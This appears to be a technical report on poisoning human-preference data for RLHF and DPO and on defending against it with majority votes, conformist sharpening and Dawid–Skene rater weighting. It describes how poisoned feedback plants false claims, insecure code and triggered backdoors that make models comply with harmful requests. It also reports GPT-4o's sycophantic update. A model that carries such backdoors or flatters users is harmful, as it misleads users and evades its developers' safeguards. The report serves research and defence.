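The insecure code is the most worrying result, because it appeared when the model was just asked to write a program. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack was easier because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so training only had to shift it from one habit to the other. Training on the false claims had to override what the model had learned about the world. In a preliminary run, the researchers raised the training set to 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, a larger share than any single user of a large product supplies. Even then, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open answers.

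The training settings also differed between the two types of question. For open questions, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. These differences may explain part of the gap between the last two columns.

The attack's success also depended on the training method. With DPO in place of KTO, its success rate was 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The 11% is far below the 65% under KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. The weakness therefore isn't confined to one loss, but its size varies a great deal between losses.

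### Whether honest users dilute an attacker

If the damage from poisoned feedback depends on the share of bad examples, a few hundred hostile user votes should have little effect among a million honest ones. But if it depends on the number of bad examples, adding honest votes won't help much. Most poisoning experiments can't show which is true, because the researchers kept the size of the data set fixed, so the share and the number rose together.

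Hillel and colleagues varied the number and share of poisoned examples in their tests with false financial news. Before any poisoning, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000 (10%), it chose the false headline 80.7% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones (about 1% poisoned), it still chose it 73% of the time.

A better-known finding of this kind mainly concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the collection grows. Hillel and colleagues cite this in support of their own result, although it is about documents rather than raters' judgements. Their own test provides direct evidence about preference data, but it covers only one subject, one type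 of question and no more than 10,000 clean examples.

The researchers suspect that the clean feedback failed to cancel the attack because it covered other subjects. If a reward model stored a separate score for every answer, a hundred votes for a false headline would raise that headline's score, and ten thousand votes on recipes and poems wouldn't change it. Honest votes on the same headline would lower it again. The clean examples in the experiment came from a general-purpose data set, so the test doesn't show how many honest votes on the same subject would undo the damage. Diluting bad feedback with honest votes probably works on questions that many people rate, and much less well on prompts that few people rate.

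The result is hard to extend to a product with millions of users. The model's weights changed once for every 33 examples. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, about every third update included a poisoned example. With ten million clean ones, only about one update in 3,000 would. The experiment didn't test whether the effect would survive that much clean training between poisoned examples. It also put every vote straight into the training set, whereas a company may filter votes or use only some of them. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test such safeguards. They did establish that a model isn't necessarily safe when only a small share of the votes are bad.

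### Reversed labels and added comparisons

The amount of poisoned feedback an attacker needs also depends on whether they reverse labels or add comparisons. Suppose 100 honest raters compare answers A and B, and 90 prefer A. An attacker who can reverse labels needs 41 reversals to give B a majority of 51 to 49. An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 81, for a majority of 91 to 90. With 1,000 honest raters who split the same way, the numbers are 401 and 801. A reversal has about twice the effect of an addition because it removes an honest judgement and adds a hostile one. Both numbers grow in proportion to the amount of honest data about the same pair.

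*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) extends this reasoning to DPO. It studies a simple policy with fixed features, where training adjusts only the weight of each feature. Each comparison pulls on these weights with a strength that depends on the slope of the loss. Reversing the label replaces this pull with one in the opposite direction. The two slopes always add up to 1, as 0.12 and 0.88 do for a two-point difference, so a reversal changes the pull by the same amount whatever the scores. The attacker can therefore calculate this effect before training starts.

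Training ends where all the pulls cancel. To make it end at a policy of the attacker's choice, the reversals must cancel the pull that the original data would exert at that policy. If $g$ is this pull, the attacker needs

$$\text{number of reversals} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength and $2\beta$ is the most that one reversal can contribute when the features have a length of at most 1. Since $g$ is a sum over all comparisons, it grows with the data set if honest raters consistently oppose the attacker's goal. If each comparison adds, on average, a tenth of a reversal's maximum effect to this pull, then 10,000 comparisons require at least 1,000 reversals, and 100,000 require at least 10,000.

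Some goals are impossible because the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons, and there may be no set of reversals whose effects add up to the required total. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. Attacks are harder when the comparisons vary in many ways, because the effects of the reversals then point in different directions and add up to less.

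They also tested two methods for finding the right labels to reverse. From 50 comparisons in Reddit-based preference data, the researchers picked seven to reverse and used the resulting policy as the target. Both methods found the seven reversals. This shows that the methods can find an attack that needs few reversals when one exists, but it doesn't show how many reversals a harmful goal would take.

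An attacker who has planned which comparisons to reverse can often get the same result with fewer reversals. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, such as length. Reversing one comparison whose answers differ by four units has exactly the same effect on training as reversing four comparisons whose answers differ by one unit. With many features, the effect depends on the total of these differences for each feature. If there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels give the same totals and so the same reward model, and the attacker can pick the set that needs the fewest reversals. Kusaka and colleagues turned the search for that set into a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve. In their simulations, this reduced the number of reversals once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

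On real data, the method reduced the number of reversals modestly. Starting from 5% of labels reversed, it needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, 8% to 13% fewer on a set of 73,907, and no fewer on a set of 3,820, where the features outnumbered the training comparisons. The smaller attack on Anthropic's data was also weaker, increasing the length of the smallest model's answers by 27% instead of 55%. Even with the largest reduction, the attacker would have to reverse about 5,600 labels there. A larger data set lets the attacker cut more from the original plan, but the attack doesn't necessarily need fewer reversals in total.

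The theory of added comparisons seems to suggest the opposite. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many added comparisons are enough for an attacker to reach a chosen policy, and in their main formulas this number grows in proportion to the clean data. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker needs a large number, but the formulas are upper bounds, so a smaller number might also be enough. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so it is meaningless when the clean data set is large.

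Their calculation does explain why an added comparison has limited force. Once the model has reached the attacker's goal, it agrees with the added comparison, and a comparison that matches the scores pulls only weakly. If the model scores the two answers $m$ points apart, the comparison's contribution is

$$\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

which never exceeds 0.28. In their construction, the attacker adds as many comparisons as it takes for these contributions to balance the opposing pull of the clean data. If the clean comparisons have no bearing on the attacker's subject, their pull is close to zero however many there are, and the attack stays cheap. This fits the result with the false headlines. If every clean comparison opposes the attacker, the cost rises with the data, as it did when the number of honest raters went from 100 to 1,000.

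The two theories differ mostly in what the attacker can do. Kusaka and Yang and their colleagues let the attacker reverse any label in the data set but not add anything new. Nika and colleagues let the attacker write pairs of answers with any difference in features, but not change the honest labels. Both theories assume that the attacker knows the clean data and the features. Their main results also assume that the features stay fixed during training and that training finds the exact optimum.

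Real attackers are weaker than the ones in these theories. A corrupt annotator can reverse only the labels in their own batch, which may not include the comparisons most useful to an attack. A product user can't reverse anyone's labels, write the answers or see the rest of the data. The theories are most useful to a developer planning for a worst case, such as a break-in that exposes the whole data set.

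### Poisoning several training stages

Before a model learns from preferences, it usually trains on example answers, and an attacker may poison those too. Sanderson and colleagues studied both stages together on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, 4,500 of the examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

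Clean preference training then brought that rate down to nearly zero, whether it used DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. But the backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, so the clean training had probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

Combining the two attacks mattered most when there was a separate reward model. Reversing 5% of the reward model's comparisons and poisoning the example answers each had almost no effect alone. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. A developer who had tested each attack separately would have judged both harmless. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion.

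With DPO, poisoning the preference data could work without poisoning the first stage. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preferences gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preferences also gave 100%. The researchers describe this as a better use of the same 1.5% total, but the two data sets differ in size, so the number of bad examples wasn't the same. The balance between the stages also mattered, since poisoning 2% in the first stage and 0.5% in the second gave a success rate of only 60.8%.

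Two attackers can interfere with the same model without knowing about each other. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger and poisoned the preferences through DPO, both triggers made the model's answers worse. If a prompt contained both, the later stage's trigger dominated. The order of clean stages also mattered. When the model was trained on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning, a clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor from the example answers so well that a poisoned reward model could not revive it. A backdoor introduced during DPO survived into the last stage when the reward model was also poisoned.

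## Following the majority: when it filters bad feedback and when it does not

Honest feedback on other subjects may do little to cancel poisoned votes for a false headline. A developer can get opposing votes on the same subject by sending each item to several raters, then follow the majority. Following a majority works well when people judge independently and are right more often than not, which are the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019, *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*). The theorem's arithmetic also shows that a few hostile raters can spoil a vote.

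### Five raters and one wrong dose

Suppose that one of two answers about a painkiller states the wrong dose. Five raters judge the pair independently, and each has a 70% chance of picking the correct answer. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$10\,(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5\,(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.837$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the five raters can be right, respectively. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, and with 25 raters it is right 98.3% of the time. If each rater had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five would be right 31.7% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

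If one of the five is replaced with a hostile rater who always picks the wrong dose, the majority is right only when at least three of the four honest raters are right, which happens 65.2% of the time. This panel is less reliable than a single honest rater, but more reliable than picking one of the five at random, which would give the correct answer 56% of the time.

With two hostile raters, the vote is correct only when all three honest raters are right, which happens 34.3% of the time. Picking one rater at random would be better, at 42%. Voting amplifies the average rater's lean, so it helps when average accuracy is above 50% and hurts when it is below.

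Careless raters do much less damage. If the two bad raters click at random instead of always choosing the wrong dose, the majority is still right 72.1% of the time.

### How many hostile raters a majority can withstand

In a large crowd, the luck of individual raters evens out. Let $b$ be the share of raters who always pick the wrong answer, and $p$ the chance that each of the others is right. The share of correct votes will be close to $(1-b)p$, and the majority is right as long as this exceeds one half:

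$$(1-b)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

At $p = 0.7$ the breakdown point is about 29%. It is below 50% because honest raters' mistakes add to the hostile votes. If 29 of 100 raters are hostile, the 71 honest ones cast about 50 correct votes and 21 wrong ones, so the wrong side also gets about 50 votes. The breakdown point reaches 50% only if honest raters never make mistakes.

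| Accuracy of each honest rater | How often two honest raters agree | Correct majority among five honest raters | Breakdown point of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 17% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% | 29% |
| 84% | 73% | 97% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 44% |

If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, InstructGPT's labellers would belong in the 84% row. On the same assumption, the level of agreement about persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* would imply that its raters were about 67% accurate, and hostile raters could then overturn a large vote if they made up 26% of the pool.

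Few developers collect enough judgements per item for the large-crowd formula to apply. Small panels become less accurate well before the breakdown point, because some of them contain several hostile raters by chance. Suppose a tenth of a large pool is hostile, each item goes to five raters at random, and a randomly chosen rater is right 63% of the time. The majority is then right on 73.3% of items, down from 83.7% with no hostile raters. A large crowd with the same hostile tenth would still be right almost every time.

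The accuracy $p$ also varies between items. Raters may catch an obvious error 95% of the time but a subtle one only 55% of the time, so the breakdown point for the subtle error is 9%. An attacker who can choose which items to judge will do best by choosing those that honest raters find hard, so a breakdown point calculated from average accuracy overstates the protection.

### Rules between copying and voting

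A conformist rule favours the more common option by an amount that depends on the size of the majority. It lies between a majority vote, where that size makes no difference, and a label that preserves the share of raters who chose each option.

The idea comes from research on cultural evolution, which models how habits and beliefs spread as people copy one another. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) gives the strict definition of conformity. If 60% of a group do A, a conformist learner adopts A with a probability above 60%. A learner who copies one person at random adopts A exactly 60% of the time, and so usually ends up with the majority but isn't a conformist in this sense.

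In the simplest model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, each learner observes three people. As Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2021), in *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*, restate it, the share of A changes from $x$ to

$$x' = x + D\,x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

where $D$ measures conformity. If $D$ is zero, learners copy at random and the share doesn't change. If $D$ is positive, a majority grows, and if $D$ is negative, it shrinks. As $D$ approaches its upper limit of 1, the formula becomes $3x^2 - 2x^3$, which is the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people do A. So a majority vote among three raters is the most conformist rule that this model allows. It turns 60% support into a 64.8% chance of the label "A".

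Denton and colleagues also discuss a version with more than three people, where the strength of conformity can depend on the majority's size. Learners might eagerly follow a 60% majority but turn away from a 95% majority because it seems too popular.

Morgan and colleagues use a formula with a single exponent, here called $f$:

$$q = \frac{x^f}{x^f + (1-x)^f}$$

The rule raises the odds of A to the power $f$. At $f = 1$ the shares don't change, and as $f$ grows the rule approaches a majority vote. At $f = 2$, a 10% share falls to 1.2%, a 40% share falls to 31%, and a 60% share rises to 69%.

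This rule filters out small amounts of bad feedback quite well. If a tenth of the raters are hostile and the rest agree, the hostile raters' share of the signal drops from 10% to 1.2%. But a sincere minority of the same size would lose just as much influence, because the formula uses only the size of a group. The share of a 16% minority would drop to 3.5%.

Researchers disagree about how closely people follow the majority. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults judged rotated shapes, saw their group's answers and could then revise their own. Participants changed their minds in a conformist pattern, especially when the group had more than ten other members. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, used a more everyday setting. They invited zoo visitors to write or draw answers on cards, and varied what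 earlier visitors seemed to have done. Visitors chose each option roughly in proportion to how common it already seemed, and showed weak conformity at most.

In conformist learning, the chance of adopting an option follows an S-shaped curve as its share of the population grows. Acerbi and colleagues warn that random copying can produce the same curve. It appeared in their simulation of 100 individuals when everybody copied at random from the same five people, because a small group is usually more uniform than the whole population, just as two coin tosses are more likely to match than ten. If five raters supply most of a data set, their labels may likewise look more one-sided than the opinions of the whole pool, even though nobody has applied a conformist rule. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* defends the curve as evidence of conformist learning.

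People may also learn from experience whether to follow a majority. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, a 2025 experiment, two groups of participants first had different experiences of how other people's choices related to rewards. On their first choice in the test phase, 92% of one group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the other. A fixed exponent $f$ can't adapt in this way because it doesn't depend on whether the majority was right in the past.

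### How ordinary training sharpens a majority

Standard RLHF can act as a conformist rule even if the developer never chose one. The derivation below is this report's own arithmetic from the training formulas, not a published result.

Take one prompt with only two answers, and let $x$ be the share of raters who prefer A. The pooled loss is lowest when the reward model predicts this share exactly, so the difference between the two scores is

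$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The best policy under the penalty $\beta$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the starting model $\pi_0$ gives both answers the same probability, it cancels, and

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi(A) = \frac{x^{1/\beta}}{x^{1/\beta} + (1-x)^{1/\beta}}$$

This is the conformist formula with $f = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the raters' shares. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, and a 60:40 split among raters becomes about 98:2 in the policy's answers. An answer preferred by 16% of raters would appear about once in 16 million responses. DPO has the same optimum, so leaving out the reward model doesn't change the result.

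The derivation assumes that the data contain enough equally weighted comparisons to measure $x$, that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers often stop training before the optimum, which weakens the effect. Multiplying all the scores by a constant $k$ before reinforcement learning changes the exponent to $k/\beta$. Training in two rounds with the same reward model doubles the exponent if the second round penalises departure from the first round's policy.

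The starting model also matters. Suppose it writes B a hundred times as often as A. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% majority for A multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so the trained policy would still choose B 63% of the time.

The sharpening protects clear majorities against poisoned labels but makes close ones fragile. If 100 raters split 90:10 in favour of A and an attacker reverses 20 of the labels for A, the split becomes 70:30, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy still picks A more than 99.9% of the time. If the raters split 60:40, the same 20 reversals change the policy from picking A 98% of the time to picking B 98% of the time. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of raters who favour an answer raises the policy's probability of picking it by about $1/\beta$ percentage points, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an answer with 51% support is picked about 60% of the time.

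A developer could also apply the conformist formula to the labels, sharpening the share of votes for each pair before training the reward model. With two answers, this has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. For example, an exponent of 2 on the labels with $\beta = 0.2$ gives the same policy as unaltered labels with $\beta = 0.1$.

With three or more answers, the two methods can disagree. In the example with three colours, the pooled loss ranked red first, as a Borda count would, and lowering $\beta$ enlarges red's lead. If the developer first sharpens the shares with $f = 2$, blue's 60% majorities over red and green each rise to 69%, while red's unanimous win over green stays at 100%. Blue then totals about 1.38 wins per rater to red's 1.31, so blue comes first. Any exponent above about 1.7 puts blue first.

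Sharpening the labels requires several raters per pair, and it exaggerates chance majorities in small panels. If 60% of a large pool prefer A, at least four of five randomly chosen raters will favour B about 9% of the time. With $f = 2$, sharpening turns a four-to-one split into sixteen to one.

None of the works mentioned so far trained a reward model with an explicit conformist rule, so their results don't show how well such a rule would work on real preference data.

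### Counting labels or counting raters

A majority can mean most raters or most labels, and the two can differ when some people submit more comparisons than others. Morgan and colleagues analyse the same ambiguity in social learning, where an observer may count the individuals who do something or the times it is done. In their example, two people perform behaviour A 25 times each, while three people perform behaviour B 10 times each. Most individuals do B, but 50 of the 80 observed instances are of A.

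Their study is a mathematical model and doesn't test which of the two people count. If a share $x$ of individuals do A, and they do it $r$ times as often as the others do B, then the share of instances is

$$x_i = \frac{r x}{r x + (1-x)}$$

If a minority makes up a fraction $x$ of the population and its members are $r$ times as active as everyone else, it supplies most of the instances once $x$ exceeds $1/(1+r)$. The minority must make up just over 25% of the population if its members are three times as active, and just over 9% if they are ten times as active.

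The pooled loss gives each label equal weight, so a minority of raters can outweigh the majority by submitting more labels. Suppose 10% of raters prefer B, the answer without the warning, and each of them submits ten times as many comparisons as each of the other raters. They supply 53% of the labels. Under the assumptions of the previous derivation, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would choose B about 74% of the time. If each rater had equal weight, it would almost never choose B.

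The active minority need not be hostile. Morgan and colleagues point out that $r$ can also stand for how noticeable a behaviour is, or how often people do it in public. Among product users, it might reflect who bothers to rate answers. If a quarter of users are annoyed and rate answers three times as often as satisfied users, they will supply half of the ratings.

Repeated copying can enlarge the effect of even a small difference in activity. In another of their examples, 31% of people do A, they do it 1.5 times as often as the others do B, and everyone follows a conformist rule with an exponent of 1.5. Observers who count individuals adopt A with probability 23%, and A eventually dies out. Observers who count instances see a share of 40% and adopt A with probability 36%, which is more than the original 31%, so A spreads until everybody does it, although it started as a minority by both counts.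 A single round of training on fixed judgements doesn't have this loop, but one could arise if users' habits adapted to the model and the developer then trained on their new ratings.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people following a majority count the individuals or the demonstrations they see. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports a direct comparison with 31 students. All of them watched four demonstrations of how to get a reward out of a box, three with unnecessary steps and one without. One group saw four people give one demonstration each. The other group saw two people, one of whom gave all three demonstrations with unnecessary steps. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many unnecessary steps they copied. This is consistent with the students counting demonstrations, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate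 difference.

A larger study, *The development of human social learning across seven societies*, showed 605 children aged 4 to 14 a video of a box with three coloured pipes. Three children in the video each dropped one ball into the same pipe, and a fourth dropped three balls into another, so both pipes received the same number of balls. Every ball earned a toy. The youngest and oldest viewers followed the three children most reliably, which the number of balls can't explain.

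The pattern was weaker in the middle of the age range. *Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning* distinguishes following the majority from copying a randomly chosen instance, which would lead to each pipe equally often. It finds that random copying and following the minority both peak in middle childhood.

Even a preference for what more people do may not come from a wish to conform. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* suggests that learners may be sensitive in general to how many different sources they encounter something in. The number of sources also matters when a developer collects labels. If one rater has a peculiar standard, more labels from that rater will repeat it, but labels from other raters give the developer a chance to catch it.

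Whether to count labels or raters therefore depends on why raters disagree. If they share a standard and make independent mistakes, each new comparison adds about the same amount of information, so counting labels makes the best use of the data. If they hold different standards, the developer probably wants to know how common each standard is, which requires counting raters, for example by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater submitted.

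That can waste a lot of data. If ten people each submit 500 comparisons and another 5,000 people submit one each, dividing the weights cuts the ten people's share of the influence from 50% to 0.2%. If everyone shared one standard, the 10,000 comparisons would then estimate it only about as precisely as 5,020 equally weighted ones. Counting raters also assumes that each account belongs to a different person, so an attacker who opens a hundred accounts gets a hundred votes.

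### Majorities in mixed populations

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is right for everybody. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, relax this assumption by simulating a mixed population of two groups whose best behaviours may be the same, somewhat different or opposite. Individuals can learn by themselves, with errors, or copy members of the previous generation. Each also has a visible marker, which may or may not reliably show their group. Individuals whose behaviour suits their group better have more offspring, who inherit their way of learning with small changes.

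Preferring to copy people with the same marker helps when learning alone is error-prone, the population is diverse enough to make indiscriminate copying unreliable, and the markers are informative enough about what works for whom. This preference usually helps conformist learning too. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla note that it is unclear whether conformists should copy a majority in which their own group is poorly represented.

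Suppose that A is the best option for 80% of people and B for the other 20%, and that people who decide alone choose their own best option 70% of the time. Then 62% of people who decide alone choose A, so anyone who follows the majority of a large sample will also choose A. Following the majority therefore raises the share of people who choose their own best option from 70% to 100% in the larger group, but lowers it from 70% to zero in the smaller one.

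The average over everybody rises from 70% to 80%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would count the vote as an improvement.

Both groups would do well if people followed the majority within their own group. A developer could do something equivalent by holding a separate vote and training a separate policy for each group, but this takes more raters. A random panel of five contains on average one person from the smaller group, so a vote among five of its members would take about 25 randomly chosen raters. The developer would also have to know which group a user belonged to before the model answered, and a wrong guess would give that user the other group's answer.

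### When most raters make the same mistake

The other condition of the jury theorem, independence, fails when raters share a weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed too much of what they said. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check, and noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. Most of these users were presumably sincere, but their errors didn't cancel out because many people like agreement and so erred in the same direction.

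Shared mistakes limit how much extra raters can help. Suppose a persuasive but false answer fools every rater on 20% of items, and on the rest each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, as in the first example. But a majority of five is right on only 78.7% of items, compared with 83.7% when all errors are independent, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%.

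A developer who compared the two pools by agreement rate would choose the one whose majority is less reliable. Two raters with independent errors and 70% accuracy agree on 58% of items, while two raters with these shared errors agree on 82.5%, because they always agree when they are both fooled.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, simulated cases in which the bias affects most of the evaluators. They call an evaluator sycophantic if it rewards whatever the AI system already tends to do, whereas the term usually describes a model that flatters the user. In one test, a simulated agent moved around a grid in search of a goal worth 20 points. It lost 50 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 points for stepping onto "candy". The agent never saw these values, only the evaluators' ratings. Eighty percent of the evaluators rated the candy at +10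 and the lava at only −1.

An agent trained on the average rating went for the candy, and so did one trained on the median, a common defence against outliers. Without random noise, the average rating of lava is −10.8 and the median is −1. The median is further from the truth here because the ratings from the honest fifth of the evaluators don't affect it, while they do pull the average towards the true value.

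Similarly, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forwards learned to stand still when 80% of its evaluators penalised speed. In a simpler test with ten possible actions, Ghasemi and Crowley also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others. With 80% biased evaluators, the method did no better than a plain average, because the biased evaluators agreed with one another and so looked reliable.

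Dawid–Skene worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased, showed early signs of trouble at 40% and collapsed at 60%. The tipping point was near 50%, higher than the 29% for raters with 70% accuracy, probably because the honest evaluators' random errors averaged out over many ratings, so as a group they were almost always right.

More ratings can't correct such a bias. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if the evaluators' favourite action differs from the best one, any algorithm that successfully maximises their ratings will keep losing true value at a steady rate. If the favourite action is worth one point less than the best, the agent loses 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, apart from a smaller adjustment for the steps on which it tries other actions.

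One remedy is for the agent to occasionally check the ratings against a fact known from outside the crowd, such as that lava is dangerous, and give less weight to evaluators who contradict it. An agent using this method learned the right behaviour even when 80% of the evaluators were biased.

The result depends on the biased evaluators lying about something the agent can check. In the grid test, they misjudged both lava and candy, and the check on lava exposed them. An evaluator who told the truth about lava and lied only about candy would have kept their influence. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the main limitation is that people must write the checks by hand. A chatbot developer could write a check that catches raters who approve of answers with a wrong drug dose, but a check for raters who approve of too much praise would be much harder to write.

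## Estimating which raters and labels to trust

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one of them is right far more often than the others. The Dawid–Skene method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to reliable raters. It works when several people have judged the same pairs of answers, even if nobody knows which judgments are correct.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

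In a simple version, each rater has one accuracy $p$, the chance of picking the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which they picked the guessed answer.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

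The weights in step 3 follow from probability theory. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be right before anybody votes. A rater picks A with probability $p$ if A is right and $1-p$ if B is right, so a vote for A multiplies the odds of A by $p/(1-p)$. If raters err independently, these factors multiply and their logarithms add up, which gives each vote a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and one who clicks at random has a weight of zero. A rater with an accuracy of 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for B is evidence for A. Suppose the 0.9 rater picks A and the 0.6 and 0.2 raters both pick B. The total in favour of A is $2.20 - 0.41 + 1.39 = 3.18$, so A has a 96% probability of being right, even though it lost the vote by two to one.

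The repetition matters because the first guesses can be poor. Take the earlier panel of four honest raters, each with 70% accuracy, and one hostile rater who always picks the wrong dose. If they judge a large number of pairs, the procedure runs as follows:

| Labels from | Correct labels | Estimated accuracy of each honest rater | Estimated accuracy of the hostile rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 75% | 35% |
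| First weighted vote | 91.6% | 75% | 8% |
| Second weighted vote | 99.2% | 71% | 1% |
| Third weighted vote | 100% | 70% | 0% |

The majority's labels are just accurate enough to show that the hostile rater is usually wrong. Reversing that rater's votes improves the labels, and the improved labels make the hostility easier to detect. The panel ends up more accurate than five honest raters because reversing the votes of a rater who is always wrong gives the right answers.

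This calculation picks the more likely answer in each round. Dawid and Skene's full method instead keeps a probability for each answer and allows for a rater making different kinds of mistakes at different rates.

### Honest majorities and known answers

With two hostile raters among the five, the procedure fails, even though the honest raters outnumber them. The majority vote is right only 34.3% of the time. The hostile raters agree with it on 65.7% of pairs and the honest raters on 64.3%, so the hostile raters get slightly larger weights and the labels don't change. Keeping probabilities makes the result worse, because the procedure eventually treats the hostile raters as perfect and the honest ones as right only 30% of the time.

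That conclusion fits the votes as well as the truth does. Swapping every right answer for the other one, and every accuracy $p$ for $1-p$, leaves the probability of each pattern of votes unchanged, so no method can choose between the two versions from the votes alone. The developer has to assume that the raters as a whole are right more often than wrong, or add some questions with known answers. A few such questions may be enough, because the procedure has already sorted the raters into groups and the known answers are only needed to show which group is right. The questions won't help if hostile raters recognise them and answer them honestly.

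A rater who lies selectively, perhaps to make a model repeat one false headline, is harder to catch. If a rater with 90% accuracy starts to lie about one subject that makes up 5% of their work, their overall accuracy falls to 85.5% and their weight from 2.20 to 1.77. They keep most of their influence, even on the subject they lie about.

### Weighted votes compared with majority votes

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested the Spectral Meta-Learner, a weighted vote that Parisi and colleagues proposed in 2014 and that needs no repeated rounds. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If A and B are each the right answer half the time, and two raters with accuracies $p$ and $q$ err independently, the average product of their votes is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 this is 0.16, and for 0.9 and 0.2 it is −0.48. The method gives each rater a weight,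 chosen so that the products of the weights match these averages as closely as possible across all pairs of raters. A rater with accuracy $p$ then gets a weight roughly proportional to $2p-1$, so raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would get weights in the proportion 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6.

The researchers simulated raters with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the range an earlier study found among people. They drew 100 crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters) and had them compare movements of a simulated walking figure. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew when the raters differed more in accuracy, as expected, because equally accurate raters get equal weights and the two votes then give the same result.

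Small improvements in the labels could still add up during training, because what the reward model learns affects how the figure moves next, and therefore which questions come next. In one crowd of 15, the weighted labels were about 4 points more accurate and produced better behaviour on all three simulated tasks. In another crowd, the two kinds of labels were about equally accurate, and the benefit was minimal. Chhan and colleagues did ten runs for each result, dropped the best two and the worst two, and averaged the other six.

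Their method needs every rater to judge every pair. With 15 raters, 15,000 judgements cover only 1,000 pairs. Many developers would rather have one judgement on each of 15,000 pairs.

### Trusting, ignoring or flipping a rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this cost by estimating trust while they train the reward model. Their method works with one judgement per pair, because the scores link raters who have never judged the same pair. It changes the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$:

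$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(x,A) - r(x,B))\big)$$

If $\alpha_k = 1$, this is the usual formula. If $\alpha_k$ is near zero, the rater's choices barely depend on the scores, and the reward model learns almost nothing from them. If $\alpha_k$ is negative, the rater tends to choose the lower-scoring answer, and training treats each of their choices as a preference for the other answer.

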